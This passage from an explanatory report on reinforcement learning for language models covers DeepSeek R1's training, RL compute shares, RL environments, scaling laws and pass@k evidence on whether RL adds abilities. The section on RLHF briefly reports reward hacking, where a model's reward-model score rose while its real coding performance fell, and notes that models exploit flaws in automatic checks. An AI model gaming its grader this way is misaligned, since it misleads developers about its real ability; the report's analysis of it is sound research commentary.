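R1-Zero was also unpleasant to use. It mixed English and Chinese, was hard to read, and followed instructions poorly. DeepSeek built R1 from the same base in four stages:

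1. SFT on a few thousand solutions, most of them R1-Zero's own correct work, which people and DeepSeek-V3 had rewritten in a readable style.
2. RL on checkable problems, with an extra reward for staying in one language. This reward slightly lowered performance.
3. SFT on about 800,000 examples. Around 600,000 were reasoning answers sampled from the stage 2 model and filtered for correctness, and the rest covered writing, translation and other general tasks.
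4. RL on a mixture of checkable problems and general requests, with reward models grading the general ones.

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | R1-Zero | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | R1 (stage 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (%) | 39.2 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (%) | 59.1 | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| Codeforces rating | 1,134 | 1,444 | 1,534 | 1,687 | 1,746 | 2,029 |
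| SWE-bench Verified, software repair (%) | 42.0 | 43.2 | 39.6 | 44.6 | 45.6 | 49.2 |
| IFEval, following format instructions (%) | 86.1 | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, preferred answers (%) | 70.0 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

R1-Zero was much better than DeepSeek-V3 at mathematics but much worse at the things users notice in a chat. The later training stages restored most of the lost instruction-following ability and raised the AlpacaEval score above DeepSeek-V3's, with almost no loss in mathematics.

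Stage 3 is the most interesting result for separating the contributions of RL and SFT. DeepSeek went back to the original base model and trained it with SFT alone, and it reached 78.1% on AIME. RL had produced the good solutions, but a model could then learn from them by imitation. DeepSeek also used the same 800,000 examples to train six smaller Qwen and Llama models, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, a process called distillation. The distilled models had no RL of their own but reasoned better than the ordinary post-trained versions.

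### How this differs from RLHF

The important change was in what produced the score, since RLHF is also reinforcement learning and GRPO works with either kind of grader. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey of reasoning methods, reports that the original DeepSeekMath model used GRPO with a trained reward model.

Long training against a reward model, the predictor of human preferences used in RLHF, leads to reward hacking. As DeepSeek trained against its helpfulness reward model, the score kept rising while performance on Codeforces problems fell. DeepSeek therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage, compared with 10,400 steps of rule-based scoring for R1-Zero. Models also exploit flaws in automatic checks, but training against these checks can run much longer before the score becomes meaningless. This is why RLVR could use large amounts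 of compute when RLHF could not.

Human judgement also limits what RLHF can reward, because a rater who can't tell which of two proofs is sound can't supply a useful label. A program that checks answers against the correct one can reward a method that no rater would have thought of.

Mathematics and programming came first because they already had large collections of problems whose answers could be checked easily and fairly reliably. DeepSeek used about 80,000 reasoning questions for R1, covering mathematics, code, science and logic. It left out mathematical proofs because they were too hard to check, and used multiple-choice questions for science. Programming competition sites did not publish their hidden tests, so DeepSeek had an earlier model write programs to generate test cases, then kept the cases that correct human submissions passed and incorrect ones failed.

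Pretraining also helped. It included enough mathematics and code for base models to solve some problems, and GRPO has nothing to reinforce without those early successes.

Real software engineering was harder to train on because each check took a long time to run. DeepSeek had done little RL on it, so R1 improved only slightly over DeepSeek-V3 in this area. SWE-RL avoided slow tests by using GRPO with a score that compared the model's code change with the one human developers made. It solved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified, according to *Reasoning Beyond Limits*. Writing had no comparable check, and DeepSeek called RL for such tasks an open problem.

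### RL's share of training compute

In January 2025 Dario Amodei wrote, in an essay quoted by Epoch AI, that every developer was still spending little on RL. R1-Zero is one example. Its RL took about 100,000 GPU-hours, which Khatri and colleagues put at 3.75% of the compute used to pretrain its base model. Epoch AI had earlier relied on an estimate of about 20% for R1, but DeepSeek's own accounts now give a much lower number. At $2 per GPU-hour, R1-Zero, R1 and the creation of their SFT data cost $294,000 in total. That is about 5% of the $5.576 million that *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a fully open model, gives as the cost of DeepSeek-V3.

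OpenAI increased RL compute quickly. When it announced o3, OpenAI (2025) wrote that it had raised training compute by another order of magnitude and still saw clear gains. Epoch AI concludes that this almost certainly means ten times o1's RL compute, not ten times its total compute. On OpenAI's chart, a version of o1 with one ten-thousandth of o3's compute already scored about 25% on AIME, which would be implausible if the axis included pretraining. OpenAI has not published how much RL compute either model used. If o1 had the same ratio of RL to pretraining compute as R1-Zero, and o1 and o3 used similar amounts of pretraining, o3's ratio would be nearly 40%, but that is only a guess.

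xAI claimed a much larger share for Grok 4, released in July 2025. *Grok 4* (2025) describes RL "at pretraining scale" on a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, with more than ten times the compute of earlier RL runs. The phrase could mean that RL used as much compute as pretraining, or only that it ran on a cluster of similar size. R&D World reported Elon Musk as saying at the launch that training had grown tenfold from Grok 3 to Grok 4. His remark doesn't show which meaning is right, because RL equal to Grok 3's pretraining would only have doubled the total.

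Cursor, which makes a programming tool, gave the clearest statement. *Introducing Composer 1.5* reports that the company scaled RL by a factor of 20 on the same pretrained model it had used for Composer 1, and that post-training used more compute than pretraining the base model had. If nearly all of that post-training was RL, Composer 1's RL must have used at least about 5% of the base model's pretraining compute. The announcement does not give the size of the base model, and a smaller model would have made it easier for post-training compute to exceed pretraining compute.

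| Model | Best available figure for RL compute |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 3.75% of pretraining |
| OpenAI o3 | about 10 times o1; share unknown |
| Grok 4 | "at pretraining scale"; no total published |
| Composer 1.5 | post-training as a whole exceeds pretraining |

RL's share of compute rose sharply at these companies, but developers can train a good reasoning model with a small share. Epoch AI estimates that RL used less than 1% as much compute as pretraining for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra, and less than 0.01% as much for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning. Both models were first trained by SFT on the output of stronger reasoning models, so another developer had already run the RL that made those training examples possible.

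Figures for the final run also leave out experiments. The Olmo team tried four learning rates for SFT, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours, so choosing that one setting took almost 37,000 GPU-hours. Pretraining still accounted for most of Olmo 3's GPU-hours.

Cursor's later models show that the base model matters even when post-training's share is high. Before applying RL to Composer 2, Cursor continued pretraining the open base model Kimi K2.5 on mostly code. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush reports that lower pretraining loss led to better results after RL. Cursor kept the same base for Composer 2.5 but has since begun training a much larger model from scratch with ten times the total compute.

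### From exam questions to RL environments

RL made developers less dependent on text but created a need for suitable problems, and Epoch AI warned in 2025 that a shortage of them could slow progress. Developers first used up the easy sources, such as exams and programming contests. To train agents that search the web or work in business software, they had to build environments for the agents to practise in.

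An RL environment combines a task, the software through which the model acts, and a grader. Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments* gives a similar definition. The simplest case is a maths question with a known answer, since the model needs no tools. For a programming task, the environment contains a copy of a code repository, a description of the bug, an operating system for running commands, and tests that pass only if the fix works. SuperAnnotate, a company that sells training data, describes a simulation of the sales software Salesforce in which the model has to update a customer's record after a call or send a deal for approval.

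Training on such tasks spread quickly in 2025. OpenAI used RL to train o3 to decide when to use search, code and other tools, and xAI did something similar with Grok 4. *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes how Alibaba built custom environments for a search agent and generated its training data automatically. By December, DeepSeek had a system for producing agent tasks in bulk. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) credits it with substantial improvements in how well the model generalised and followed instructions in complex settings.

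Agent tasks use more compute per attempt, because the model may take many actions before the grader scores the result. *Glasseek* (2026), a recipe for training a search agent with 9 billion parameters, used 100 updates, each with 16 prompts and eight attempts per prompt. These 12,800 attempts took 1,536 GPU-hours, or about seven minutes of GPU time each. R1-Zero needed a little over one minute of GPU time per solution, even though it activates about four times as many parameters for each token. The hardware may differ, so the comparison is rough.

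Building environments for reinforcement learning became an industry. For *An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments*, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at startups and AI laboratories and found that environments for business workflows were growing fast after an early focus on maths and code. They cite a September 2025 report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. SemiAnalysis counted more than 35 companies selling them. Some hire developers to copy the interface of a site such as DoorDash, at about $20,000 per site, and OpenAI bought hundreds of these copies to train its ChatGPT agent. At that price, 300 copies would cost about $6 million, less than 1% of the budget Anthropic reportedly discussed.

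The price of a training environment varies widely with the detail required. A realistic copy of the workplace chat program Slack can cost more than $300,000, according to SuperAnnotate, which attributes the figure to Epoch AI. AutoEnv, a system in which language models write the environment code, makes environments for about $4 each, according to *The Training Grounds* (2026). Cheap environments aren't substitutes for expensive ones, because a model that has only practised in simple, predictable settings may fail in real software.

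The cost of the compute used to train on a task affects how much a developer should pay for the task itself. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes that each attempt uses 500,000 tokens at $15 per million, or $7.50 per attempt. With 64 attempts per task, compute for each task costs $480 in one training run and $2,400 over five. On those assumptions, saving a few hundred dollars on a task would not be worthwhile if it made the task less useful.

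Mechanize sells environments, so it benefits if developers accept this argument. It also attributes the group size of 64 to DeepSeek-R1, but DeepSeek reports 16. With 16 attempts, the estimate falls to $120 per run and $600 over five runs. That still justifies paying for careful work on long agent tasks, though not as much as Mechanize suggests. It justifies paying much less for a short maths problem.

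## What additional reinforcement learning compute buys

Developers could plan large pretraining runs because they could use scaling laws to predict roughly how far the loss would fall. RL had no comparable law until October 2025, when Khatri and colleagues, mostly at Meta, published one based on more than 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments. In their curve, performance rises steeply with compute and then flattens towards a ceiling, so RL can sustain progress for long only if developers keep finding ways to raise that ceiling.

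### A scaling law with a ceiling

The law relates a model's pass rate, R, to the compute spent on RL, C:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

R₀ is the pass rate at the start of RL. A is the ceiling, the pass rate the model would approach with unlimited RL compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs. Raising B or lowering C_mid lets the model approach the ceiling with less compute, but doesn't raise the ceiling.

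The group trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 maths problems, making many passes through the set. Every 100 updates, they tested it on 1,000 similar held-out problems, with 16 attempts at each. For their largest run, they fitted the curve to the results up to 50,000 GPU-hours and continued training to 100,000. They left out the first 1,500 hours, when the pass rate tends to follow a different pattern. The fit gave a ceiling of 64.5%, an exponent of 1.70 and a midpoint of 10,909 GPU-hours, and the later results fell close to the predicted curve. Refitting to the whole run raised the ceiling only to 65.5%.

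Those constants imply the following:

| GPU-hours | Share of the total possible gain |
|---|---|
| 5,000 | 21% |
| 10,909 | 50% |
| 25,000 | 80% |
| 50,000 | 93% |
| 100,000 | 98% |
| 200,000 | 99% |

The second 50,000 GPU-hours therefore added less than 5% of the total gain, or at most 3 percentage points. A change this small is easier to predict than the doubling of compute suggests. Still, the run did distinguish a flattening curve from a steadily rising one, because a trend that added the same amount with each doubling would have overshot by up to 5 points. The power law used for pretraining did badly. Fitted to the same results, it implied a ceiling of 100%, which dropped to 74% when the fit started at 5,000 hours instead of 1,500.

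A pass rate can't exceed 100%, so some flattening is inevitable on any fixed test. But this model was levelling off while it still failed more than a third of its attempts.

Other groups have found the ceiling hard to estimate from ordinary runs. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) points out that the curve flattens only after very long training, so a shorter run can't identify the ceiling reliably. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the S-shaped law with a simpler one in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. They fitted both laws to two RL runs on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, then extended the runs to nearly twice the compute. The two laws were often almost indistinguishable within the fitted range. Beyond that range, the run trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the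 simpler law, while the run trained on mathematics and code levelled off. Predictions held up well on mathematics but were unreliable on coding and planning. Khatri's group had tested their law only on problems like those in training, so its good fit is little evidence of how RL compute affects other abilities.

### What raises the ceiling

Khatri and colleagues found that some choices that look like technical details, such as numerical precision, changed the ceiling. The software that generates answers and the software that updates the model compute slightly different probabilities for the same token, and these differences distort the updates. Using 32-bit arithmetic in the model's last layer reduced the mismatch and raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%.

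The ceiling also depended on the rule for updating the model. Under GRPO and its variant DAPO, a token stops contributing to the update once its probability has moved too far in one round. CISPO, a newer rule, still uses that token but caps its weight, and it reached a much higher ceiling than DAPO. Even changing DAPO's limit on how far a probability could rise changed its ceiling.

Other choices mostly changed the speed. These included how to average the updates over tokens and answers, how to scale the advantages, and whether to penalise long answers. Generating new answers while training continued, instead of alternating between the two, reduced idle time and made training much more efficient, but only slightly affected the ceiling.

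The group combined the best options in a recipe called ScaleRL and then undid them one at a time. Every version reached the same ceiling to within the 2-point margin of error. Even going back to DAPO mainly slowed training. So a choice that raises the ceiling of a weak recipe may add little to a good one, and developers can't expect such improvements to keep adding up.

Larger batches, longer answers and a larger model did raise the ceiling of the finished recipe:

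| ScaleRL run | Midpoint (GPU-hours) | Exponent B | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: 8 billion parameters, 768 answers per update | 2,542 | 1.92 | 61.0% |
| Longer answers, up to 32,000 tokens | 11,272 | 1.89 | 64.5% |
| Larger batches | 10,909 | 1.70 | 64.5% |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 4,242 | 1.65 | 71.0% |

Longer answers and larger batches each raised the ceiling by 3.5 points but more than quadrupled the compute needed to reach the midpoint. A developer who compared them with the standard recipe in a short run would have rejected both. The larger model had the highest ceiling, and it outperformed the smaller one using a sixth of the RL compute.

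A better base model is therefore one of the most effective ways to get more from RL. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* trained small models from scratch and found that pretraining loss predicted their performance after RL. Among the smallest models, with 20 million parameters, it also predicted the ceiling on that performance. The best split of compute between pretraining and RL changes with the budget, but RL's returns depend on pretraining at every budget.

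### Ord's exchange rate

Toby Ord compares RL compute with inference compute on the part of the curve before it flattens. He starts with OpenAI's two o1 charts, which each cover about a hundredfold range of compute. Across that range, more inference compute raised AIME accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while more RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%.

Each tenfold increase in inference compute adds 30 points, and each tenfold increase in RL compute adds 16.5. Gaining 60 points through RL would take 60 ÷ 16.5 = 3.6 tenfold increases, or about 4,300 times the compute. Ord treats the RL slope as exactly half the inference slope, so by his calculation the same gain would take four tenfold increases, or 10,000 times the compute. Under that assumption, using ten times the RL compute raises the score about as much as using three times the inference compute.

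Ord checked the rule against later models. On OpenAI's chart for o3, accuracy rose from about 26% to 88% as RL compute increased 10,000-fold. That is 15.5 points per tenfold increase, which agrees well with the rule. To reach the same scores, o1 needed about three times as many tokens as o3, as the rule predicts for a model with a tenth of the RL compute. Ord found the same threefold difference between o3 and GPT-5, but this is weak support because OpenAI has not said how much RL compute GPT-5 used.

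Poor returns didn't matter while RL was a tiny part of training, but each tenfold increase in RL compute adds more compute than the one before. The table shows how much each increase multiplies total training compute. The last column gives the amount of serving compute at which the savings from shorter answers offset the extra training compute, assuming each increase lets a developer cut answers to a third of their length at equal performance.

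| RL compute as a share of pretraining | Total training compute multiplied by | Serving cost needed to break even, relative to earlier training cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1% to 10% | 1.09 | 0.13 times |
| 10% to 100% | 1.8 | 1.2 times |
| 100% to 1,000% | 5.5 | 6.8 times |
| 1,000% to 10,000% | 9.2 | 12 times |

The first step pays for itself almost immediately. The third is worthwhile only if serving the model over its lifetime costs nearly seven times as much as training it did. A very popular model might reach that level, so RL beyond the size of pretraining may still be worth the money, though the expense is no longer small.

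In October 2025 Ord thought, based on a chart in the Grok 4 launch video, that xAI had already used as much compute for RL as for pretraining, and that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably close. Ord expected perhaps one more tenfold increase to be worthwhile. Ord also estimated how much RL compute would produce a jump as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Earlier estimates suggested that 100 times the pretraining compute is worth about 1,000 times the inference compute. Since a tenfold increase in RL compute gives half the gain of a tenfold increase in inference compute, the same jump would take 1,000,000 times the RL compute. No developer could afford that once RL used as much compute as pretraining.

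### How much one attempt can teach

Ord's other argument, in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), may explain the poor returns. In pretraining, the model learns from every token. Specifying one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits of information. A well-trained model can already partly predict the token, so Ord estimates that each one provides about 3 bits of new information for most of pretraining.

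In RL with a pass-or-fail grader, the model may write thousands of tokens before it gets a score. If it succeeds with probability p, the score carries on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This is 1 bit when p is 50%, 0.47 when it is 10% and 0.08 when it is 99%. The score is worth most when the model solves about half of its attempts.

With 10,000 tokens per attempt, the model can learn at most 0.0001 bits per token from the score, 30,000 times less than in pretraining. Ord guesses that software tasks which take a person an hour and a half need about a million output tokens, so the limit would be about 3,000,000 times lower than in pretraining. The gap widens as developers train agents on longer tasks.

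However, these figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, as Ord acknowledges, and some bits are much more useful than others. Knowing whether a solution worked helps more with solving problems than knowing the exact wording of a forum comment. At one bit each for correctness, the 5.3 million solutions in the RL run of DeepSeek's R1-Zero gave it less than 0.7 megabytes of information, yet its AIME accuracy rose about fivefold. K2-Horizon's pretraining text, at 3 bits per token, holds more than 5 million megabytes. Developers can also provide more than one bit per attempt by giving partial credit, though Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits that way.

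Ord thinks RL succeeds because it teaches a narrow range of skills very well. DeepMind's game-playing agents became far better than people at the games they practised, but learning one game usually interfered with learning another. Pretraining, by contrast, covers thousands of subjects that nobody chose to target. If Ord is right, a rising benchmark score is now weaker evidence of abilities outside the benchmark than it was in the days of GPT-3 and GPT-4.

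When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked models in 2026 to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The same models kept improving at tasks with checkable answers. This is consistent with a lack of information per token being the cause, but doesn't establish it, because developers also do less RL on tasks that call for judgement, for which they have no good grader. Cheng and colleagues found no simple pattern either, as the same maths training had opposite effects on Qwen and Gemma models' performance on many other tasks.

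### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that RL improves models largely by letting them make use of longer answers, but disputes how much this will slow progress. It mainly argues that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Because each token cost more, the total cost fell by less than the token count, about threefold in eight months, or a little over fivefold a year.

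Epoch AI estimates that the cost of doing a given task with a language model generally falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. It falls because smaller models learn to imitate larger ones, models learn to reason more concisely, and both chips and software improve. At a factor of 10, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $500 two years later. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks may exaggerate the trend, because small models trained to imitate large ones do especially well on them and can be fragile elsewhere.

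This is a good response to the worry that long answers will keep AI expensive. It is weaker evidence that RL compute can keep improving the most capable models, because the first model to reach a new level still comes at full cost.

Epoch AI's doubts about the exchange rate bear more directly on that question. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes of its o1 charts, and the slopes are estimated from only a few points. Better algorithms can also change the slopes. Epoch AI observes that ScaleRL's curve is more than twice as steep as GRPO's in the experiments by Khatri's group. If RL curves in general became twice as steep, the 10,000-fold increase in Ord's rule would shrink to 100-fold, because the same gain would take two tenfold steps instead of four. Those experiments used much less compute than o1 or o3, so they show only how sensitive Ord's figure is to the slope.

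The exchange rate also doesn't apply to tasks that a model without the extra RL could not do at any answer length, and Epoch AI thinks many of METR's tasks are like this. Ord's figures are best read as a rough description of maths problems in 2024 and 2025. The argument about cost is more robust, because RL becomes expensive to scale once it uses as much compute as pretraining, whatever the exact slope.

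### A one-time boost?

Several commentators used this cost argument to predict a slowdown. Once RL compute matched pretraining, it could grow only as fast as the total budget. If that budget grew fourfold a year, the next hundredfold increase would take more than three years. On this view, RL gave progress a one-time boost, after which the pace would return to normal.

The acceleration itself is fairly clear. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds it in measures other than Epoch's own capability index, though it cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. One of these measures is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a long-run doubling time of 196 days, or growth of about 3.6-fold a year, whereas growth since 2024 had been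 closer to tenfold a year.

In early 2026 one commentator expected growth to slow during the year and return fully to the old rate in 2027, but said AI help with research might speed it up instead. Another forecast, described in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, started from Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of about five hours and gave 24 hours as the most likely figure for the end of 2026, compared with a little under 20 on the old trend. Within about a month, the forecaster thought 24 hours was too low.

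Progress sped up in 2026 on the available measures. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that METR examined Anthropic's research that autumn and concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. That earlier period covers most of the supposed one-time boost, so progress was faster after the boost than during it. Progress on Anthropic's own capability index sped up 1.9-fold, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Outsiders cannot check all of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026)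 also found fast progress in publicly available models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

Progress looks less dramatic in everyday work inside AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with figures from OpenAI and Google on tasks their own staff give to models. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations did. This is good evidence against using benchmark horizons to forecast performance on real work. The one-time-boost view predicted slower progress than in 2025, and this comparison doesn't show that.

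The prediction for 2026 was therefore wrong, but the reasoning about RL may still be right, because other things changed at the same time. For example, Cotra and colleagues describe a faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss, which can't be a direct effect of RL on the same models. METR thinks AI systems doing research caused most of the speed-up at Anthropic, though it found no decisive evidence. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, attributes part of the recent acceleration to RL reducing the research effort needed for progress.

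Some people who called RL a one-time boost also expected pretraining to become the main source of progress again as new data centres opened. Their forecast has been more accurate than the forecast of a general slowdown. Nobody has yet observed what happens when RL compute keeps growing while pretraining stays the same, so the claim that RL alone could not have sustained the pace of progress is untested.

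### Most research compute goes elsewhere

All these comparisons count only the compute in a model's final training run. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that these runs account for a small part of companies' spending on research and development compute. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on this compute in 2024, 9.6% of it on the final runs of released models. Two Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, disclosed their spending when they listed their shares in January 2026. Over slightly different twelve-month periods, Z.ai spent $216 million, 12.3% of it on final runs, and MiniMax spent $141 million, 22.6% of it on final runs. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, and models that the companies never released.

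These estimates are very uncertain. One video model, Hailuo 02, may have cost MiniMax between $5 million and $51 million to train, and excluding the Hailuo family lowers MiniMax's share to about 12%. But in all three cases, most of the spending went to something other than final runs.

This makes RL's share of a final run a poor guide to how much a company invests in RL. Suppose that RL made up 5% of OpenAI's final runs in 2024, or about $24 million. If only a tenth of the other $4.5 billion went to RL experiments, that would add $450 million, nearly 20 times as much. OpenAI has not published the real split. Some spending also belongs to both stages, such as running a reasoning model to write synthetic text for the next model's pretraining.

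The comparison between RL and pretraining also depends on whether it is made in dollars or FLOP. Denain and Wu assume that RL uses chips much less efficiently than pretraining because the model spends much of its time generating answers. If so, a dollar buys fewer operations in RL than in pretraining, and a comparison in FLOP understates the relative cost of RL.

The same figures soften Ord's argument about cost. When RL already uses as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL makes the final run use 5.5 times as much compute. OpenAI spent 9.6% of its research compute on final runs in 2024. For a company with that share, the increase would raise total research compute by only about 43%, provided that its experiments did not grow too. They probably would, since Khatri's group found that small RL runs can be misleading about which recipe is best at scale.

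## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or draws out existing ones

More RL might teach a model something new, or it might only make the model do reliably what it could already do sometimes. If RL only improves reliability, pretraining limits what post-training can achieve. The view that pretraining sets this limit was common before reasoning models, because early post-training was brief and mostly changed how models answered people.

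### The older view

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) provided the early evidence in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They trained InstructGPT using about 13,000 prompts for SFT, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for RL. Human raters preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, raters preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, but this fell to 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. A better prompt closed part of the gap without any training, so GPT-3 must already have had some of the ability.

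OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) says post-training "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had. The company reasoned that post-training could teach little because it used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. The argument was fair in 2022, but it doesn't apply to a model such as Cursor's Composer 1.5, whose post-training used more compute than the pretraining of its base model.

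In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on only 1,000 examples (about 750,000 tokens), without RL. On 300 test prompts, crowd workers rated its answer as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and as good as or better than that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 65%. The researchers proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis" that a model gets nearly all its knowledge and capabilities from pretraining, and that later training teaches it which formats to use with people.

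LIMA's results support the hypothesis for ordinary chat. The prompts were requests for things like travel plans, parenting advice and stories, and a rater's preference between two such answers is weak evidence of whether a model can solve a hard maths problem. Even on these prompts, raters preferred GPT-4's answers to LIMA's 57% of the time.

In Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, Nathan Lambert argues for a broader version of the idea, in which post-training extracts and amplifies useful behaviour already in the base model. Lambert compares this to a Formula 1 season, in which teams start with a new chassis and engine and then gain a lot of speed from aerodynamic changes. One of Lambert's own projects raised a model's average score from 35 to 48 without changing most of its pretraining. But Lambert rejects the word "superficial", because the behaviour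 includes long chains of reasoning as well as style.

Lambert's best evidence is that RL on a few thousand maths problems can beat SFT on millions of examples, which would be surprising if the model had to learn the mathematics from scratch. The comparison somewhat overstates how little data RL needs, because a model attempts each problem many times. Lambert accepts that post-training can teach new skills, and that it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new.

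### Measuring ability with many attempts

To separate ability from reliability, researchers let a model try each problem many times. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Researchers don't know p, so they sample n answers, where n is at least k, and count the number c that are correct. They then calculate the chance that a random selection of k of those answers contains at least one correct one:

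$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

For example, if 2 of 128 answers are correct, the estimate of pass@64 is 75.2%.

Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@64 at the same time. Suppose a test has two problems, and RL makes the model much better at one and much worse at the other:

| | Before RL: pass@1 | Before RL: pass@64 | After RL: pass@1 | After RL: pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
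| Problem A | 30% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| Problem B | 5% | 96.2% | 0.1% | 6.2% |
| Average | 17.5% | 98.1% | 45.1% | 53.1% |

GRPO could produce this result. With eight attempts per problem, the untrained model fails all eight attempts at problem B about two-thirds of the time, and GRPO gets no training signal when every attempt fails. Meanwhile, GRPO keeps reinforcing the method that works on problem A, which may be the wrong one for B.

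The trained model is better for a user who wants one answer, but the untrained model is better for a user who can generate 64 answers and reliably find the correct one, for example by running a program's tests.

### Base models catch up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared open models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and visual problems, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the models without RL caught up and generally overtook them. On Minerva, a maths benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its RL-trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

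The group also followed one 7-billion-parameter Qwen model through training on 2,000 problems from a collection called Omni-MATH:

| RL steps | Training problems: pass@1 | Training problems: pass@256 | Held-out problems: pass@1 | Held-out problems: pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

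Pass@256 on held-out problems fell mostly after step 150, when pass@1 on those problems had nearly stopped rising. At 128 problems per step, 450 steps go through the training set about 29 times, so some of the drop in pass@256 may come from training too long on too few problems.

The base model did not score higher in every comparison. In a test of six RL algorithms, all six trained models slightly outscored it at 256 attempts per problem on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, and three of the six did so on the held-out Omni-MATH problems. These differences are small enough to treat as ties.

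Still, the RL-trained models solved almost no problems that the models they started from had not. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once. The trained version solved 19, all among those 23. On a group of programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, only one of which the starting model had not solved.

A model could guess an AIME answer by luck, since every answer is a whole number below 1,000. The group read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems and, for both models, usually found at least one valid solution per problem. They checked only a handful of problems, but the programming results show the same pattern, and a wrong program rarely passes all its tests by luck.

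The group also claims that every line of reasoning the trained model uses was already present in the base model. The direct evidence for this is more limited. The base model gives high probability to the trained model's answers, but the group showed this on only two AIME problems.

Unlike the models trained with RL, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model however many attempts each was allowed. SFT can therefore add abilities when the examples come from a stronger model. This contradicts the superficial alignment hypothesis even if Yue and colleagues are right about RL. They left open whether more RL, better exploration or tasks with many rounds of interaction would change their RL result.

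Whether an ability is "already present" is also a matter of degree. A language model gives every possible text a nonzero probability, so with enough attempts it would write any solution. The practical test is whether RL can make a model solve problems that it would not otherwise have solved in any feasible number of attempts.

### New combinations of old skills

One way to pass that test is to combine skills the model already has. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, first used next-token training to teach a model made-up operations on strings of letters. For example, if f reverses a string and g writes it twice, applying f and then g to "ab" gives "baba". RL then taught the model to carry out combinations it had never seen, including chains of more than two operations after training on shorter ones. The ability also carried over to a different task whose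 individual operations the model already knew. Next-token training on the same data did not produce these abilities.

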